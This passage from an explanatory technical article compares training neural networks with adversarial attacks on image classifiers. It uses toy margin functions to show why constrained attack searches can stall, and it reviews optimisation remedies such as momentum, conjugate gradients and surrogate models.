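Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which raises a layer's slope from, say, 0.01 to 1.01. Through 50 such layers, the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.6, whereas without the connections it would shrink to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its original size.

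Widening a network helps by joining separate valleys, as described earlier. It also made the sharpness rise less in experiments by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads consistently lowered the final loss on their artificial tasks, probably because each head gives the network another chance to find the right pattern.

### Training and attacking compared

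Training and attacking differ in several ways that affect how often the search fails.

| | Training | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | Thousands to billions of weights | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of pixel values, or a short text |
| Region | Usually unlimited | Usually a small region around one input |
| Who shapes the surface | The trainer | The defender |
| Success | Low average loss over many examples | One wrong answer |
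| Best possible result | Often known to be close to zero | Unknown |

Attacks search fewer dimensions than training does, but in the coin-toss argument the chance that a critical point in N dimensions is a minimum is 2⁻ᴺ, which is already about 10⁻²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a clothing picture. The boundary of the permitted region matters more, because a search can stop there on a steep slope, as in the opening section, and the argument covers only points where the slope is zero.

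Suppose that an attacker can change each of the 784 pixels by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and that the margin is 900 plus the sum over all pixels of

0.3δ − δ²

This surface has minima only because of the limits. Each pixel can end at either −1 or 1, so all 2⁷⁸⁴ corners of the region are local minima. Small steps from a random start take about 57% of the pixels to −1, which lowers the margin by 1.3 each, and the rest to 1, which lowers it by only 0.7 each. The final margin averages about 81 and varies by about 8 from run to run, so even 100,000 restarts would almost certainly all fail. Yet setting every pixel to −1 gives a margin of about −119, which is a misclassification. In this case the attacker could find that error by starting from the original image. But close agreement between random restarts doesn't show that they came near the best possible result, and the same doubt applies to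 Mądry and colleagues' restarts on images.

Limits also weaken the guarantees about saddle points. Without limits, only an extremely thin set of starting points leads to an ordinary saddle, but projection can send a whole block of starting points to one. Suppose an attacker adjusts u between −1 and 1 and v between 0 and 1, where v is the brightness of a pixel that can't go below black, and the margin is u² + 4uv + 0.5. From u = 0.5 and v = 0.1, plain gradient steps of 0.1 times the slope drive v to 0 at once and then shrink u toward 0, where the margin is 0.5. Nearby starting points lead to the same place, although the margin is −2.5 at u = −1 and v = 1.

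*Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (2018) proves that this can happen to projected gradient descent from a random start, and conjectures that noise may not fix it. Noise would free the search in the example with u and v, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. *Escaping Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2018) gives a method that works if quadratic functions are easy to minimise over the allowed region. They are easy to minimise over a ball, which is the region an ℓ₂ budget allows, but not in general over the box that an ℓ∞ budget allows. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2026) still describes the problem as far more complex with constraints than without them.

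Success also means different things in training and in attacks. The trapped networks of Safran and Shamir accounted for at least 98% of the variation in their targets, which would be good enough for many purposes, but an attack that lowers the margin by 98% has failed because the margin is still positive. Any minimum below zero is good enough for an attacker, though, even if it is not the lowest. A trainer can usually recognise a failure because the loss stays high, whereas an attacker who stops at a positive margin may have missed an error or may have had none to find.

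Training can also last long enough to cross a long plateau, since a run may take tens of thousands of steps. Attacks often stop after 20 to 100 steps, so a region that only delays training could make an attack fail. Restarts partly make up for this, because an attack on one image takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, while few people can afford to train a large model more than once.

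### Which remedies carry over

Training remedies that change only the search carry over to attacks most easily. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares the altered image to the weights, the attacked model to the training data, and other models to the test data, so fooling those other models corresponds to doing well on new examples. On this basis, the paper borrows a form of momentum from training. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that momentum can help attacks leave poor local maxima of the loss and fool other models more often. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also borrows adaptive step sizes from training. Auto-PGD likewise shrinks its steps as it runs.

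Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* that narrow valleys sometimes also hold back attacks that follow the steepest slope. Their attack combines each new gradient with the previous direction, a method designed for such surfaces. On most of the robust models they tested, it found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD in fewer steps. They attribute much of this improvement to a more varied search, so the result isn't clear evidence that narrow valleys were the main obstacle.

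PGD's signed steps move x and y at the same speed on f, so the difference in steepness no longer slows the search. But if the valley runs diagonally, both slopes usually have the same sign, and each step goes straight across the valley. The signs differ only in a thin strip along the bottom, which large steps keep jumping over. Smaller steps can land in that strip and start moving along the valley. In the river picture, shrinking the steps mostly reveals progress that training has already made, whereas an attack in a diagonal valley may make no progress until the steps shrink.

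An attacker can't use normalisation, skip connections or extra width, because they would require rebuilding the target. The closest substitutes are a different objective, a smooth approximation of part of the network, or a surrogate model. When the gradient is uninformative, a trainer can add labels for the intermediate steps, as in the experiment with sloping lines, but an attacker has no such help in finding an error hidden with cryptography. Against ordinary classifiers, a surrogate is often practical, and the attacker can design it to be as easy to search as possible, but an error found on it still has to fool the target.
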